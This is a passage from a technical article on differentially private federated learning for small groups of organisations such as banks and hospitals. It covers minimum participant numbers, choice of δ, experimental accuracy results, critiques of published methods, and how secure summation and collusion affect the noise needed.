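The proof assumes that the mean could lie anywhere. If the banks know beforehand that it lies in a limited range, an algorithm can guess, and p₀ is no longer close to zero. Suppose the banks want to know which of ten bands contains their average fraud rate. The least likely band then has a probability of up to 1/10 at the start, and at ε = 1 the chain of inequalities rules out only a single bank. *Finite Sample Differentially Private Confidence Intervals* (2017) contains a matching positive result for one number with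 normally distributed data. The sufficient sample size grows with the smaller of the logarithm of the range and ln(1/δ).

For a single statistic such as a fraud rate, five organisations can therefore be enough at a small ε if a rough answer will do. A model's clipped updates also lie in a limited range, since none is longer than C, but the number of distinguishable answers grows exponentially with the number of parameters, d. Suppose the aggregator wants to find the average update to within C/4. A ball of radius C in d dimensions has room for at least 2^d non-overlapping zones of that radius. With 18 or more parameters, p₀ is so small that the minimum at ε = 1 is again 12 organisations.

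Knowledge from outside the federation can lower the minimum. If the banks start from a good public model and expect only a few kinds of change to be useful, they have fewer plausible answers to choose between. The limit applies to what a group can learn from its members' data and could not have guessed, so it doesn't prevent a small group from ending up with a good model.

### What more records per organisation can achieve

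Above the minimum, Esfandiari and colleagues have good news for organisations with large datasets. Let n participants each hold m records from the same distribution, and let r be the typical distance of one record from the mean. Their algorithm estimates the mean with an error of about

r·√(1/(mn) + d/(mn²ε²)),

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term under the root is the ordinary sampling error from mn records, and the second is the cost of privacy. Both fall as m grows, so with four times as many records per organisation, the error halves. They also proved that no private algorithm can do much better.

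The algorithm works because each participant first averages its own records. With many records each, these averages lie close together, so a small clipping length around their common centre is enough, and small noise can hide any one of them. The difficult part is finding that centre privately. The algorithm picks a point at random, giving any point close to k participants' averages a weight of e^(εk). It can also pick a "garbage bucket", which means it found nothing and has a weight of roughly 1/δ. The bucket protects privacy by making the algorithm very unlikely to pick a point that only one participant's data made possible. For a point near all n participants' averages to outweigh the bucket, e^(εn) has to exceed 1/δ, which again requires n to be at least about ln(1/δ)/ε.

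However, having more records per organisation does not make joining more worthwhile. An organisation that stays out and averages its own m records has an error of about r/√m. When the error from privacy noise dominates, the shared estimate's error is about √d/(nε) times as large, a ratio that does not depend on m. Joining then reduces the error only if n is larger than √d/ε. With 10,000 parameters and ε = 1/3, the largest value the theorem covers, that takes more than 300 organisations. With 100 organisations, the shared estimate's error would be about three times that of a local one.

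This comparison assumes that the organisations' data are alike, but organisations with similar data have less reason to join. If each bank has its own customers and its own kinds of fraud, the banks' averages will differ however many records they collect. The clipping length must then cover these differences, so the noise stops shrinking. *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity* (2023) models participants who differ in both their distributions and their amounts of data. It finds that, under mild assumptions, privacy does not reduce accuracy asymptotically, but an asymptotic result is weak evidence for a group of five.

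Esfandiari and colleagues note that their method can also train models. Later papers improved on this, but these results assumed a fixed upper limit on the size of any record's gradient. *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails* (Lowy, 2026) drops that assumption, so its method works even if a few records produce extremely large gradients, as unusually large payments might. To estimate a mean, the method uses half the participants to find a rough centre, ignoring those with few others nearby. It then clips the other half's averages around that centre and adds noise. A variant for training uses the same participants for both tasks at every step. It needs on the order of 1/ε participants, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is close to the minimum that Esfandiari and colleagues proved.

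*Private Mean Estimation with Person-Level Differential Privacy* (Agarwal, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the number of people needed to estimate a mean, which includes a term d/ε, where d is the number of parameters. With 10,000 parameters and ε = 1, that term is on the order of 10,000 people, however much data each has. Lowy later reduced it to roughly 1/ε.

The method has limited practical value for a small group so far. One step of Lowy's accuracy proof requires (1000/ε)·ln(16/(δβ)) participants in the first half alone, where β is the permitted chance of failure. At ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and β = 0.1, that is about 33,000 participants in total. Such constants are usually chosen to make the proof easier, and the method may work with far fewer participants, but Lowy ran no experiments. The training result also covers only convex problems, such as logistic regression, so it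 excludes most neural networks. Lowy leaves the case of participants with differing data to future work.

### Choosing δ for a handful of organisations

By convention, δ is kept far below 1/K to guard against the worst case the definition allows. An algorithm that published each organisation's entire dataset with probability δ, and otherwise revealed nothing, would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning* (2014) warns that when δ is large, such a guarantee allows a breach with high probability. To avoid protecting many participants while exposing a few completely, Geyer and colleagues used a δ of 0.001 for 100 participants, 0.00001 for 1,000 and 0.000001 for 10,000.

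For very small groups, 1/K is so large that the rule offers little guidance. Jiang and colleagues set δ to the largest power of ten that does not exceed 1/K, which gives 0.01 for 20 hospitals and 0.1 for six. A δ of 0.1 would allow the imaginary algorithm a 47% chance of publishing at least one of the six hospitals' datasets. It also lowers the minimum number of organisations at ε = 1 from 12 to 3, but only because the guarantee is so weak.

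With Gaussian noise the effect is milder, and a large δ mainly means that the reported ε understates the privacy loss. By the formulas above, a training run with ε = 8 at δ = 0.1 has ε ≈ 14 at δ = 0.00001. Two groups of different sizes that both set δ based on K can therefore report the same ε for different amounts of protection.

A small group should instead base δ on the chance of a serious failure it would accept for one organisation. Each organisation also holds data about many people, so δ should be well below one divided by the number of people in the combined data. For a million customers, 10⁻⁸ would be a cautious choice. Choosing such a small δ adds little noise, because the noise depends on δ only through a logarithm. In the worked example at ε = 8, lowering δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ raises z from 2.7 to 3.2.

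## Accuracy measured in experiments that hid whole participants

The calculation above implies that noise that hides one participant reduces accuracy only a little in a group of 10,000 but a lot in a group of five. In experiments with five to twenty participants, the model did lose much of its accuracy to the noise, in some cases even when ε was so large that the guarantee gave almost no privacy.

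### Handwritten digits with 100 to 10,000 participants

Geyer and colleagues ran an early test in 2017 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. They sorted the images by digit, cut them into blocks and gave each participant two blocks totalling 600 images, so most participants had only two of the ten digits. They fixed ε at 8 and stopped each training run when δ reached a preset limit. For each group size, they tried many combinations of noise, local training and participants per round, and reported the best model.

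| Participants | Limit on δ | Rounds | Average participants per round | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, without noise | – | 380 | 100 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 11 | 50 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 54 | 220 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 412 | 508 | 96% |

One hundred participants with 600 images each use up the whole collection, so the larger groups received repeated images and had no additional data to learn from. The rise from 78% to 96% therefore came from hiding each participant among more others, which allowed more training rounds with less noise in each. The larger groups also had to meet a stricter δ.

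The group of 100 used up its privacy budget after 11 rounds, before its accuracy had levelled off. It reached 78% partly because noise does less harm in early rounds. In a run without noise, Geyer and colleagues found that the first updates were large and similar across participants. Later updates were smaller and differed more, so a useful average required more participants. This is why raising the number of participants per round during training improved accuracy.

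They also argued that 78% accuracy was far better than a participant could achieve alone, and that several hundred hospitals could benefit similarly. They did not report the accuracy of a participant training alone, but one that has seen only two digits can recognise at most about 20% of a test set containing all ten. By that measure, the group of 100 kept about 75% of the accuracy gain from joining.

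However, this result depends on how the data was divided. A participant with 600 images covering all ten digits could probably exceed 78% accuracy by training alone, so joining would make its accuracy worse. The argument for joining is strongest for organisations that lack whole categories of data, such as a bank that has never seen a certain kind of fraud. Even then, several other participants must have the missing category. In the group of 100, about 20 participants held each digit, so the model could learn a digit while the training hid any one of those participants.

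In *Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank*, Wang (2024) found a similar pattern when training a search engine's ranking model. With noise set for ε = 4.5, the model did poorly with 10 participants but lost little or no accuracy with 100 or 1,000. This is weaker evidence about hiding participants, because Wang's definition of privacy protects one data instance rather than a whole participant, and the noise calculation does not add up the privacy loss over the 200 training rounds.

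### Medical scans from six and twenty hospitals

Jiang and colleagues tested groups of a more realistic size on two medical tasks. For the first, they divided 25,000 CT images of the head among 20 simulated hospitals and trained a network to detect bleeding. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with bleeding above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 50%. The second task was to outline the prostate in MRI scans from six real sources. They scored it by Dice, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, from 0 to 100. Both models trained for 100 rounds.

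| Task | Noise multiplier z | ε | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding, 20 hospitals (AUC) | no noise | – | 90.9 |
| | 0.5 | 246 | 70.4 |
| | 1.0 | 72 | 68.0 |
| | 1.5 | 37 | 66.8 |
| Prostate, 6 sources (Dice) | no noise | – | 87.7 |
| | 0.3 | 597 | 41.4 |
| | 0.5 | 225 | 22.5 |
| | 0.7 | 119 | 13.6 |

These guarantees provide almost no privacy. Even the smallest ε, 37, allows one hospital's data to make an outcome 10¹⁶ times as likely. The δ from their rule, 0.01 for 20 hospitals and 0.1 for six, weakens the guarantee further. They also define neighbouring datasets by replacement but set the noise for a change of C instead of 2C, so the true ε under their definition is even higher.

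A reasonable privacy guarantee would need far more noise. For ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001 over 100 rounds, the formula from the worked example gives z ≈ 7, more than four times the largest value tested.

The bleeding model still did well above guessing, with an AUC of 70. Its network, DenseNet-121, has about seven million parameters, so at z = 0.5 the noise was roughly 66 times as long as the longest possible average update. The result confirms that this ratio alone cannot predict accuracy. The prostate model's Dice score of 13.6 means that its outline barely overlaps the prostate. Jiang and colleagues did not report what each hospital could achieve alone, but almost any working local model would score higher.

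Changing the training procedure did not solve the problem. Three other ways of combining the noisy updates gave broadly similar results, with the best reaching an AUC of 75.9 at z = 0.5. Drawing four of the six prostate sources at random in each round left Dice the same or lower. Tripling the number of rounds raised Dice from 41.4 to 57.7 at z = 0.3 but also roughly tripled ε, to about 1,800. Sending updates three times as often had similar effects on Dice and ε. As *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* explains, the privacy loss at this level depends on how many updates an organisation releases, not on how much it trains between them.

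Jiang and colleagues tried to reconstruct prostate scans from the noised updates and failed. The reconstructions had a similarity score of at most 0.05 to the originals, where 1 means identical. A very large ε may therefore still come with practical protection against this kind of attack. But they gave no score for updates without noise, so the attack may have failed for another reason. The attack also did not test whether an observer could detect a hospital's participation or infer its overall figures, both of which organisation-level protection is meant to hide.

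### Splitting each hospital into sub-clients

Jiang and colleagues proposed splitting each hospital's data at random into v sub-clients, which recovered much of the accuracy. With N hospitals, this lowers the noise on the average from zC/N to zC/(Nv).

Splitting has a cost, because smaller parts produce less consistent updates. In their measurements, the noise relative to the signal fell in proportion to 1/v, while the disagreement between updates grew in proportion to v. Splitting therefore divides the ratio of noise to disagreement by v². The models did best when this ratio was around 1/N, which gives the rule

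v = √(N · noise level / disagreement level),

where both levels are those before splitting. The method recalculates v during training.

At the three noise settings, splitting raised the AUC for bleeding to 82.4, 80.8 and 80.8, and the Dice score for the prostate to 70.6, 63.3 and 58.1. In a further test at z = 0.3, performance stayed stable with only two prostate sources.

Jiang and colleagues base their claim that splitting does no harm to privacy on a theorem that if a training procedure is (ε, δ)-private for whole hospitals, the corresponding procedure on sub-clients is also (ε, δ)-private. The proof is that changing one sub-client's data is one way of changing its hospital's data, so a guarantee for any change to a hospital covers it.

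The theorem is correct but has the wrong direction for this purpose. It derives protection for a sub-client from protection for a hospital. The method sets the noise to hide one sub-client, and would need to derive protection for the hospital from that. A direct check shows what hiding the hospital takes:

1. Removing a hospital with v sub-clients can move the sum by vC.
2. To hide that change as well as before, the noise on the sum needs a standard deviation of zvC, which is v times as much.
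3. The aggregator divides the sum by Nv, so the noise on the average is zvC/(Nv) = zC/N, exactly as it was without splitting.

Without the extra noise, a hospital split into v sub-clients has the same protection as an unsplit hospital in a run with a noise multiplier of z/v. For example, a hospital split into three sub-clients at z = 1.5 is protected only as well as an unsplit hospital at z = 0.5, so its ε is 246 instead of 37. The unsplit run at z = 0.5 had an AUC of 70.4, while the split run at z = 1.5 reached 80.8. If splitting helps only by reducing the noise, the hospitals in the split run must each have had more than three sub-clients and an ε above 246.

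Splitting might also help in some other way. Comparing a split run at z with an unsplit run at z/v would test this, because the two runs protect hospitals equally well. Jiang and colleagues instead compared runs at the same z, where the split run gives hospitals a weaker guarantee.

Their appendix does discuss converting a sub-client guarantee into a hospital guarantee, which is the direction that matters, but neither of its two results fixes the method. One is group privacy, which multiplies ε by v and also increases δ. The printed formula for δ contains ε where the derivation requires e^ε. With the correct term, an ε of 37 and a δ of 0.01 for each sub-client give a hospital with two sub-clients a δ far above 1, a guarantee that even publishing all the data would satisfy.

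The other result assumes that each round uses at most one sub-client per hospital. The aggregator then receives only N updates per round, so the noise on the average is again zC/N. No correction or published reply to the splitting argument seems to have appeared.

With splitting, the stated ε applies only to one randomly chosen part of a hospital's data, and therefore to any single scan and to any patient whose scans all fall in the same part. This could be enough for hospitals that want to protect patients and don't mind revealing their own overall figures, but they could instead use record-level protection, which allows a much smaller ε at a tolerable loss of accuracy.

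### Five participants with small tables

*Fed-IGTD* (Chushig-Muzo, Milara and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that closely matches the worked example with five banks. It used five participants, all of which joined each of 15 rounds, and a δ of 0.00001. The method turns each row of a table into a small image, with related columns placed near each other, so that a network designed for images can learn from it. The five public datasets cover diabetes, credit applications, wine quality, sonar echoes and radar signals from the ionosphere, and range from 208 to 4,898 rows.

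They increased the noise multiplier z from 0.0001, which offers no real protection, to 12. The formula in the worked example gives ε ≈ 7 for z = 3 and ε ≈ 1.6 for z = 12. They measured performance by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the per-class F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

On the ionosphere data, macro-F1 fell from about 0.95 to 0.27 as the noise increased. On the sonar data it fell from about 0.74 to 0.40, and on the wine data it ended between 0.35 and 0.40. The diabetes and credit models lost less, and partly recovered at the strictest privacy settings. More noise should not improve a model, so the recovery probably reflects chance differences between a few runs. Chushig-Muzo and colleagues separated the causes and found that the noise caused most of the drop, more than clipping or giving every participant equal weight.

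The failure at the strictest setting fits the theory, because an ε of 1.6 is below 2.8, the smallest value at which five participants can privately estimate an average that could lie anywhere.

Chushig-Muzo and colleagues also tested adding noise to a single calculation made before training. The aggregator needs the correlations between columns to place each column in the image, so each participant computes the necessary sums once and adds enough noise to hide any single row. This noise made almost no difference to accuracy, even at ε = 0.5. They conclude that the loss of accuracy becomes large when noise is added in every round of training.

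The comparison is less informative than it looks, because ε measures protection for a single row in one case and for a whole participant in the other. The small loss of accuracy also has a simpler explanation, at least on the sonar data. At ε = 0.5, the paper's formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 39c² to each participant's entries in the table of column products, where c is the maximum length of a clipped row. After the aggregator sums five participants' tables, the noise has a standard deviation of about 87c². The 166 training rows have 60 columns, so before noise the diagonal entries of the summed table average at most 166c²/60, or about 2.8c².

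The noise was therefore about 30 times as large as these entries, so the columns must have ended up in nearly random positions. Accuracy held because the network did not depend on a good arrangement of the columns. The result does not show that five participants with so few rows can compute an accurate private statistic.

Each participant also sends the minimum and maximum of every column without noise. For payment data, that would reveal the bank's largest payment, so a bank should not copy this step unchanged.

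The experiment's small dataset also limits what it can show about companies. With a fifth of the sonar rows set aside for testing, each participant had about 33 training rows, while each simulated bank in the fraud study had 200,000. More data would make the banks' updates more consistent, but would not by itself reduce the noise needed to hide a bank. The collapse at a small ε is therefore likely to occur with larger datasets too, though the exact scores will probably differ.

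The reported ε also omits the privacy loss from three rounds that Chushig-Muzo and colleagues ran without noise to choose the clipping length. A participant who changes its update arbitrarily can move the sum by up to twice the clipping length, not by at most the clipping length as they state, so their ε covers joining or leaving but not a switch to different data. They report no local-only scores, so readers cannot calculate what share of the gain from joining the federation remained under differential privacy.

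### Signs that noise has overwhelmed training

A model that has learned nothing useful often predicts the same class every time. If the larger of two classes makes up a share p of the test data, a model that always predicts that class has an accuracy of p and a macro-F1 of p/(1 + p). For three of the datasets that Chushig-Muzo and colleagues used, the scores at the strictest privacy settings are close to these values.

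| Dataset | Macro-F1 with the most noise | Always the larger class | Always the smaller class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Sonar | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Wine quality | 0.35–0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

These scores are averages over several runs, so they don't prove that each model predicted only one class. It would take seconds to check this by counting each model's predictions by class.

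Accuracy can hide this kind of failure. About two thirds of the wines belong to the larger class, so a model that always chooses that class is 67% accurate. The federated model without noise was 75% accurate. A loss of eight points might look acceptable, even though the model no longer distinguishes good wine from bad.

The effect is much stronger for fraud. If 0.5% of payments are fraudulent, a model that labels every payment legitimate is 99.5% accurate. Its macro-F1 is still about 0.5, because its F1 for legitimate payments is almost 1. The banks should look at F1 for the fraud class alone, which is zero for such a model.

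Large differences between repeated runs are another warning sign. At the strictest settings, macro-F1 on the ionosphere data ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 depending on the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. Noise is only one possible cause. When Chushig-Muzo and colleagues divided the same data very unevenly between participants, macro-F1 ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9 without any noise. Changing the seed also changed the test set, and the sonar test set has only about 42 rows, so one extra error lowers accuracy by about 2.4 points. To isolate the effect of the noise, the banks should keep the data split and starting parameters fixed and change only the random noise.

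A single run can't show this spread. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification* reports one run per setting, notes that differences of one or two percentage points may be due to chance, and recommends at least five runs. Each run on real data uses up more of the privacy budget if the banks share its results, so they should do most of this testing on public or synthetic data.

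The banks can also track the share of updates that exceed the clipping length. In *Fed-IGTD*, this share rose as noise increased on the diabetes, credit and wine data. A likely explanation is that noise pushes the shared model away from good parameters, and each participant then makes a larger update to bring it back. But a steady share doesn't show that the model still performs well, since on the sonar data it stayed around 45% while macro-F1 fell by almost half.

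## Calculating the noise needed to protect single records, and choosing who adds it

The accuracy cost of record-level protection depends mainly on how many records each organisation holds, and much less on how many organisations take part.

### How the noise shrinks with the number of records

Suppose each bank runs DP-SGD on n records, with every record's gradient clipped to length C. The noise on the sum has standard deviation zC per coordinate, whatever n is, just as the noise that hides a whole bank doesn't depend on the number of banks. The noise on the bank's average gradient is therefore

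zC/n.

The aggregator then averages the gradients of N banks. The banks draw their noise independently, so part of it cancels out and the average has noise of

zC/(n√N).

Doubling every bank's records halves this noise. Halving it by adding banks instead would take four times as many banks, because doubling their number divides the noise only by 1.4.

The worked example for hiding a whole bank used five banks, 10,000 parameters, 15 rounds and ε = 1, and required z ≈ 19. The table applies the same settings to single records. In each row, C is the maximum length of the vector that one protected unit can contribute.

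| What the noise hides | Length of the noise vector, relative to C |
|---|---|
| One bank among five | 380 |
| One record, 500 records per bank | 1.7 |
| One record, 200,000 records per bank | 0.004 |

This calculation assumes that each bank uses all its records in every round. Drawing random batches changes little, because the smaller number of contributions offsets the privacy gain from sampling, as it does when sampling whole banks. In Lowy and Razaviyayn's proof, the noise for T rounds is proportional to √T/(nε) for any batch size above a minimum, which is about 2,600 for a bank with 200,000 records and the settings above.

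Organisations rarely hold equal amounts of data. Suppose four banks have 200,000 records each and a fifth has 2,000. The small bank's average gradient then has 100 times as much noise as each of the others. If the aggregator gives all five equal weight, the combined noise is about 45 times what it would be with five large banks. Ordinary federated averaging solves this by weighting each bank by its number of records. The small bank's weight is then 100 times smaller than a large bank's, which offsets its extra noise, and the combined noise is only 1.25 times what it would be with five large banks.

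One attraction of record-level protection is that each bank can choose its own privacy budget, but a bank that chooses a stricter budget adds noise to the model they all share. If one of five equal banks picks ε = 0.1 while the rest use ε = 1, the noise in the shared model rises 4.6-fold.

### Sampling error and privacy error

Lowy and Razaviyayn worked out how this noise affects the finished model in convex problems, such as logistic regression, where the loss has no misleading local minima. They measure excess risk, which is the model's expected loss on new data minus that of the best model of the same type. When each organisation adds its own noise, the excess risk is about

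1/√(nN) + √d/(εn√N),

where d is the number of parameters. The first term is the sampling error, which remains even without noise because the group has only nN records to learn from. The second term is the privacy error. If someone adds noise only once, to the organisations' total, the privacy error falls to √d/(εnN).

Both formulas leave out constants and logarithms. They give the error as a fraction of an upper limit on how much the loss can differ between two allowed models. For five banks, 10,000 parameters and ε = 1, they give:

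| | 200,000 records per bank | 500 records per bank |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Privacy error, each bank adds its own noise | 0.0002 | 0.09 |
| Privacy error, noise added once | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Error of a noise-free local-only model | 0.002 | 0.04 |

The noise adds little error to the large banks' shared model, which still has only about half the error of a local one. The small banks would do better training alone, which gives a total error of 0.04. Their shared model has a total error of 0.11 if each bank adds its own noise and 0.06 if they add it once for the whole group.

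When each bank adds its own noise, the two errors are equal at n = d/ε², which here is 10,000 records per bank. This threshold does not depend on the number of banks, because extra banks reduce both errors by the same factor. Lowy and Razaviyayn describe the result well above the threshold as "privacy for free". Halving ε quadruples the threshold to 40,000 records.

Joining can be worthwhile slightly below the threshold, since a bank that stays out has a larger sampling error. By the same formulas, the shared model beats a noise-free local one when

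n > d/(ε²(√N − 1)²),

or about 6,500 records per bank in this example. This assumes that all the banks' data are alike. A bank that has never seen a certain kind of fraud has more to gain than the formula shows.

These thresholds apply to single records, and they are much higher for protecting customers with many payments. Hiding 30 payments at the same ε takes 30 times as much noise as hiding one. This raises the large banks' privacy error from 0.0002 to 0.007, which is worse than a local model's 0.002. The number of customers then matters more than the number of payments.

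The missing constants also matter near the thresholds. Restoring only the factor for δ, with δ = 10⁻⁵, multiplies the privacy error by 3.4 and raises the break-even point from 6,500 records to about 75,000. The large banks in the example would still benefit, with a privacy error of 0.0008. The full constants in the theorem are much larger, but mostly because the proof is loose. For 15 rounds and δ = 10⁻⁵, the theorem sets the noise about 23 times as high as the formula Lowy and Razaviyayn used for their experiments. That formula agrees closely with the z of 19 above. The banks should use the rates to see how the error changes with n, N and ε, and a privacy accountant to set the actual noise.

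Lowy and Razaviyayn also proved that no method in a broad class can do much better. Their proof requires more than a hundred organisations, but they point to an older result for small groups, which shows that the privacy error can't fall below the rate for adding noise once. For the five large banks, the best possible privacy error is therefore between 0.0001 and 0.0002.

### Banks with different data, and deep networks

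The rates above were first proved only for organisations whose records all came from the same distribution. For organisations with different data, Lowy and Razaviyayn could prove only a weaker bound, which raises the large banks' privacy error from 0.0002 to about 0.001. They left open whether the gap could be closed.

*Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (Gao, Lowy and colleagues, 2024) showed that a method can reach the original rate however much the organisations' data differ. The method trains in phases, each on half as many records as the one before, and keeps each phase's model increasingly close to the previous phase's. This stops the model from depending too heavily on particular records.

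It also needs far fewer rounds when the loss is smooth, meaning its gradient changes gradually. For the five large banks, the formulas in Gao and colleagues' paper give about 32 rounds, compared with a million for the earlier method that achieved the best rate. These estimates also omit constants and logarithms, but the difference is large enough to determine whether a group of banks could run the method.

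These theorems do not cover deep networks, because their losses are not convex. Lowy, Ghafelebashi and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Private Non-Convex Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*, explain that no practical algorithm can guarantee a low excess risk for non-convex losses in general, so they instead bound the length of the gradient at the end of training. A short gradient means that training has reached a point where the loss is nearly flat, but the model may still be poor.

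They do prove bounds on excess risk for losses that are steep wherever they are far from their minimum, and some very wide networks meet this condition. In both results, the privacy error depends on √d/(εn√N), as it does in the convex case. This supports the conclusion that records per organisation matter more than the number of organisations, but it doesn't predict a deep network's accuracy.

### What it costs to distrust the aggregator

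So far each bank has added enough noise to protect its own records without trusting anyone else. But this means the banks add noise N times, when adding it once would be enough to protect the total.

Let σ² be the noise variance that protects one record in the sum of all the banks' gradients. The baseline in *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (Heikkilä, Koskela and colleagues, 2020) is a trusted aggregator, which receives the raw gradients and adds this noise once. If each of the N banks instead adds its own noise with variance σ², the variances add up to Nσ², and the standard deviation is √N times the baseline.

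Trusting nobody therefore multiplies the noise by 100 for 10,000 phones but by only 2.2 for five banks, so a small group loses less accuracy. Whether the 2.2-fold increase matters depends on the number of records. It raises the total error from 0.0011 to 0.0012 for the large banks, and from 0.06 to 0.11 for banks with 500 records.

The organisations can avoid most of this loss of accuracy by adding the noise jointly. Each of the N organisations adds noise with variance σ²/N, so the total has variance σ², the same as with a trusted aggregator. But each organisation's gradient now has too little noise to protect its records, so the aggregator must see only the sum.

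Secure summation makes this possible. For groups of up to a few dozen, Heikkilä and colleagues use a secret key for every pair of organisations, in a scheme that works roughly as follows:

1. Each bank computes its gradient sum and adds its share of the noise.
2. Every pair of banks uses its key to generate the same random numbers. One bank adds them to its result and the other subtracts them.
3. Each bank sends the masked result, which looks random by itself.
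4. The aggregator adds up the results. The random numbers cancel, and the sum of the gradients plus the noise remains.

In an alternative for larger groups, each party splits its contribution into random-looking pieces and sends them to several servers. This is secure as long as at least one server does not cooperate with the rest. *Differentially Private Bayesian Learning on Distributed Data* (Heikkilä, Lagerspetz and colleagues, 2017) reports that an early version with ten servers took about 15 seconds, excluding encryption, to sum 10,000 numbers from each of 100 parties. Computing time should not be an obstacle, then, for five banks with a model of that size.

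Random batches can also strengthen the privacy that joint noise provides, but only if nobody outside a bank knows which of its records are in the batch. The simplest method is for each bank to include each of its records independently with a fixed probability, and to send only noise if it draws none. Heikkilä and colleagues found that this generally protects privacy better against malicious members than a more elaborate scheme that fixes the total batch size.

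Anonymising the messages is less useful for a small group. Lowy and Razaviyayn proved that a trusted shuffler, which hides who sent each noisy gradient, can reduce the error from privacy noise to the rate for adding noise once. At δ = 10⁻⁵, their theorem for ordinary Gaussian noise requires more than 300 organisations. They also give a version without this minimum, in which each organisation sends many small messages, each with a little noise.

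### When organisations collude

When the banks add noise jointly, each one knows its own noise and can subtract it from the published total. This weakens the protection most in small groups. If five banks each add noise with variance σ²/5, any one of them can reduce the variance of the noise protecting the others to 4σ²/5.

The remedy is for everyone to add a little more. If c organisations might pool what they know, the noise of the other N − c must be enough by itself, so each organisation has to add

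σ²/(N − c).

The total noise variance is σ²N/(N − c), where a single curious bank counts as c = 1. Heikkilä and colleagues proved this formula in their 2017 paper. The table gives the resulting noise as a multiple of what a trusted aggregator would add.

| Organisations | c = 1 | c = 2 | All but one collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | – | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 1.29 | 2.24 |
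| 20 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 4.47 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 10 |

The noise in the last column is the same as when each organisation protects itself. With two organisations, adding noise jointly does not reduce the noise needed, because each has to add the full σ² to be safe from the other.

Three organisations are only slightly better off. *A Hybrid Approach to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Truex, Steinke and colleagues, 2018) describes three separately owned hospitals that serve the same city and want to predict cancer risk together. Under the paper's noise rule, each hospital adds σ²/2 if none of them would share information with another. If two might share information, the third must add the full σ², which removes the saving.

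An organisation that drops out of a round has the same effect as a colluding one, because its share of the noise is missing. The value of c must cover both. Organisations are almost always online, so a small group can usually plan for few dropouts, or repeat the round if one occurs.

Underestimating c weakens the guarantee gradually. Suppose five banks plan for c = 1 and set the noise for ε = 1. If three of them collude, the other two have an ε of about 1.4. If four collude, the last bank's ε is about 2. The four can also subtract their own gradients from the sum, so secure summation no longer hides the last bank's gradient and its own noise is its only protection.

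A failure of the cryptography would also leave every bank with an ε of about 2. In a group of 10,000, each member adds so little noise that the same failure would raise ε from 1 to about 300. Adding noise jointly reduces the total noise less in a small group than in a large one, but a small group also loses less privacy if the cryptography fails.

### Other ways to avoid the extra noise

Several designs try to remove the collusion penalty. Heikkilä and colleagues suggest generating the noise inside trusted hardware, a sealed part of a processor that even its owner can't inspect. No bank then knows its own noise, so each needs to add noise with a variance of only σ²/N. They recommend the hardware only as an extra layer, since researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack it. *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* (2022) instead uses cryptography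 to stop colluding organisations from subtracting their exact shares of the noise.

Organisations can also add noise designed to cancel. In *Distributed Differentially Private Computation of Functions with Correlated Noise* (2019), each site adds independent noise plus noise that sums to zero across all sites. Together they protect each site's message even if the aggregator reads it. Only the independent noise remains in the total, which is as accurate as if one party had held all the data. The guarantee holds only if fewer than about a third of the sites collude, so five banks could tolerate at most one colluding bank.

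Another option is to keep the model encrypted throughout training and add noise only to the finished version. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) uses homomorphic encryption for this, which allows computation on encrypted numbers. On a handwriting dataset, the model trained this way reached a test loss of 1.09, compared with 2.37 when participants added noise in every round. The estimated ε was also lower, at 4.3 instead of 7.3.

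However, these values of ε come from simulated attacks, so they are not upper bounds like the others in this section, and a stronger attack could reveal more. Each participant in the experiment also stood for one person, not for an organisation with many records. Full encryption makes it hard to see whether training is going well, so Yıldırım and colleagues release noisy copies of the model from time to time. The privacy loss grows with the number of copies.

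### Choosing who adds the noise

The best arrangement depends mostly on how n compares with d/ε², the point at which privacy error overtakes sampling error.

- If every organisation has many times more records than d/ε², each should add its own noise. The extra error is small, nobody has to trust anyone else, and each organisation can set its own ε.
- If the organisations have fewer records and there are at least three of them, they should consider joint noise under secure summation. For five banks with c = 1, it halves the noise compared with protecting themselves separately.
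- Two organisations should each add their own noise, unless they have an aggregator or hardware that both trust. That would reduce the noise by a factor of 1.4.
- A group of five has little reason to show an aggregator its raw gradients. Compared with joint noise at c = 1, this lowers the noise by only about 11%. It may still suit organisations that already have a trusted partner and don't want to run secure summation.
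- If the privacy error is too large even with noise added once, as for the banks with 500 records, changing who adds the noise can't make joining worthwhile. They would need a model with fewer parameters, a larger ε or more records.

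## Accuracy measured in small groups of banks and hospitals that protected records

Noise that protects individual records reduced the benefit of joining federated training for five simulated banks by about 15% at ε = 10 and by about half at ε = 1. In a group of 13 cities with around a hundred records each, the noise removed all of the benefit at ε = 8.

These figures show how much of the accuracy gain from joining remains under differential privacy, where the gain is measured against a local-only model without noise. A negative share means joining makes the organisation worse off. The share is unreliable when the gain is small. If joining adds 0.02 to a score and repeated runs differ by 0.01, chance can move the share by 50 percentage points.

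### Fraud detection at five simulated banks

In the fraud simulation by Roth and colleagues, the banks protected single payments and trained for 100 rounds at three values of ε.

| Model | Mean F1 | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, no noise | 0.920 | 100% |
| Shared, ε = 50 | 0.889 | 89% |
| Shared, ε = 10 | 0.879 | 85% |
| Shared, ε = 1 | 0.791 | 53% |
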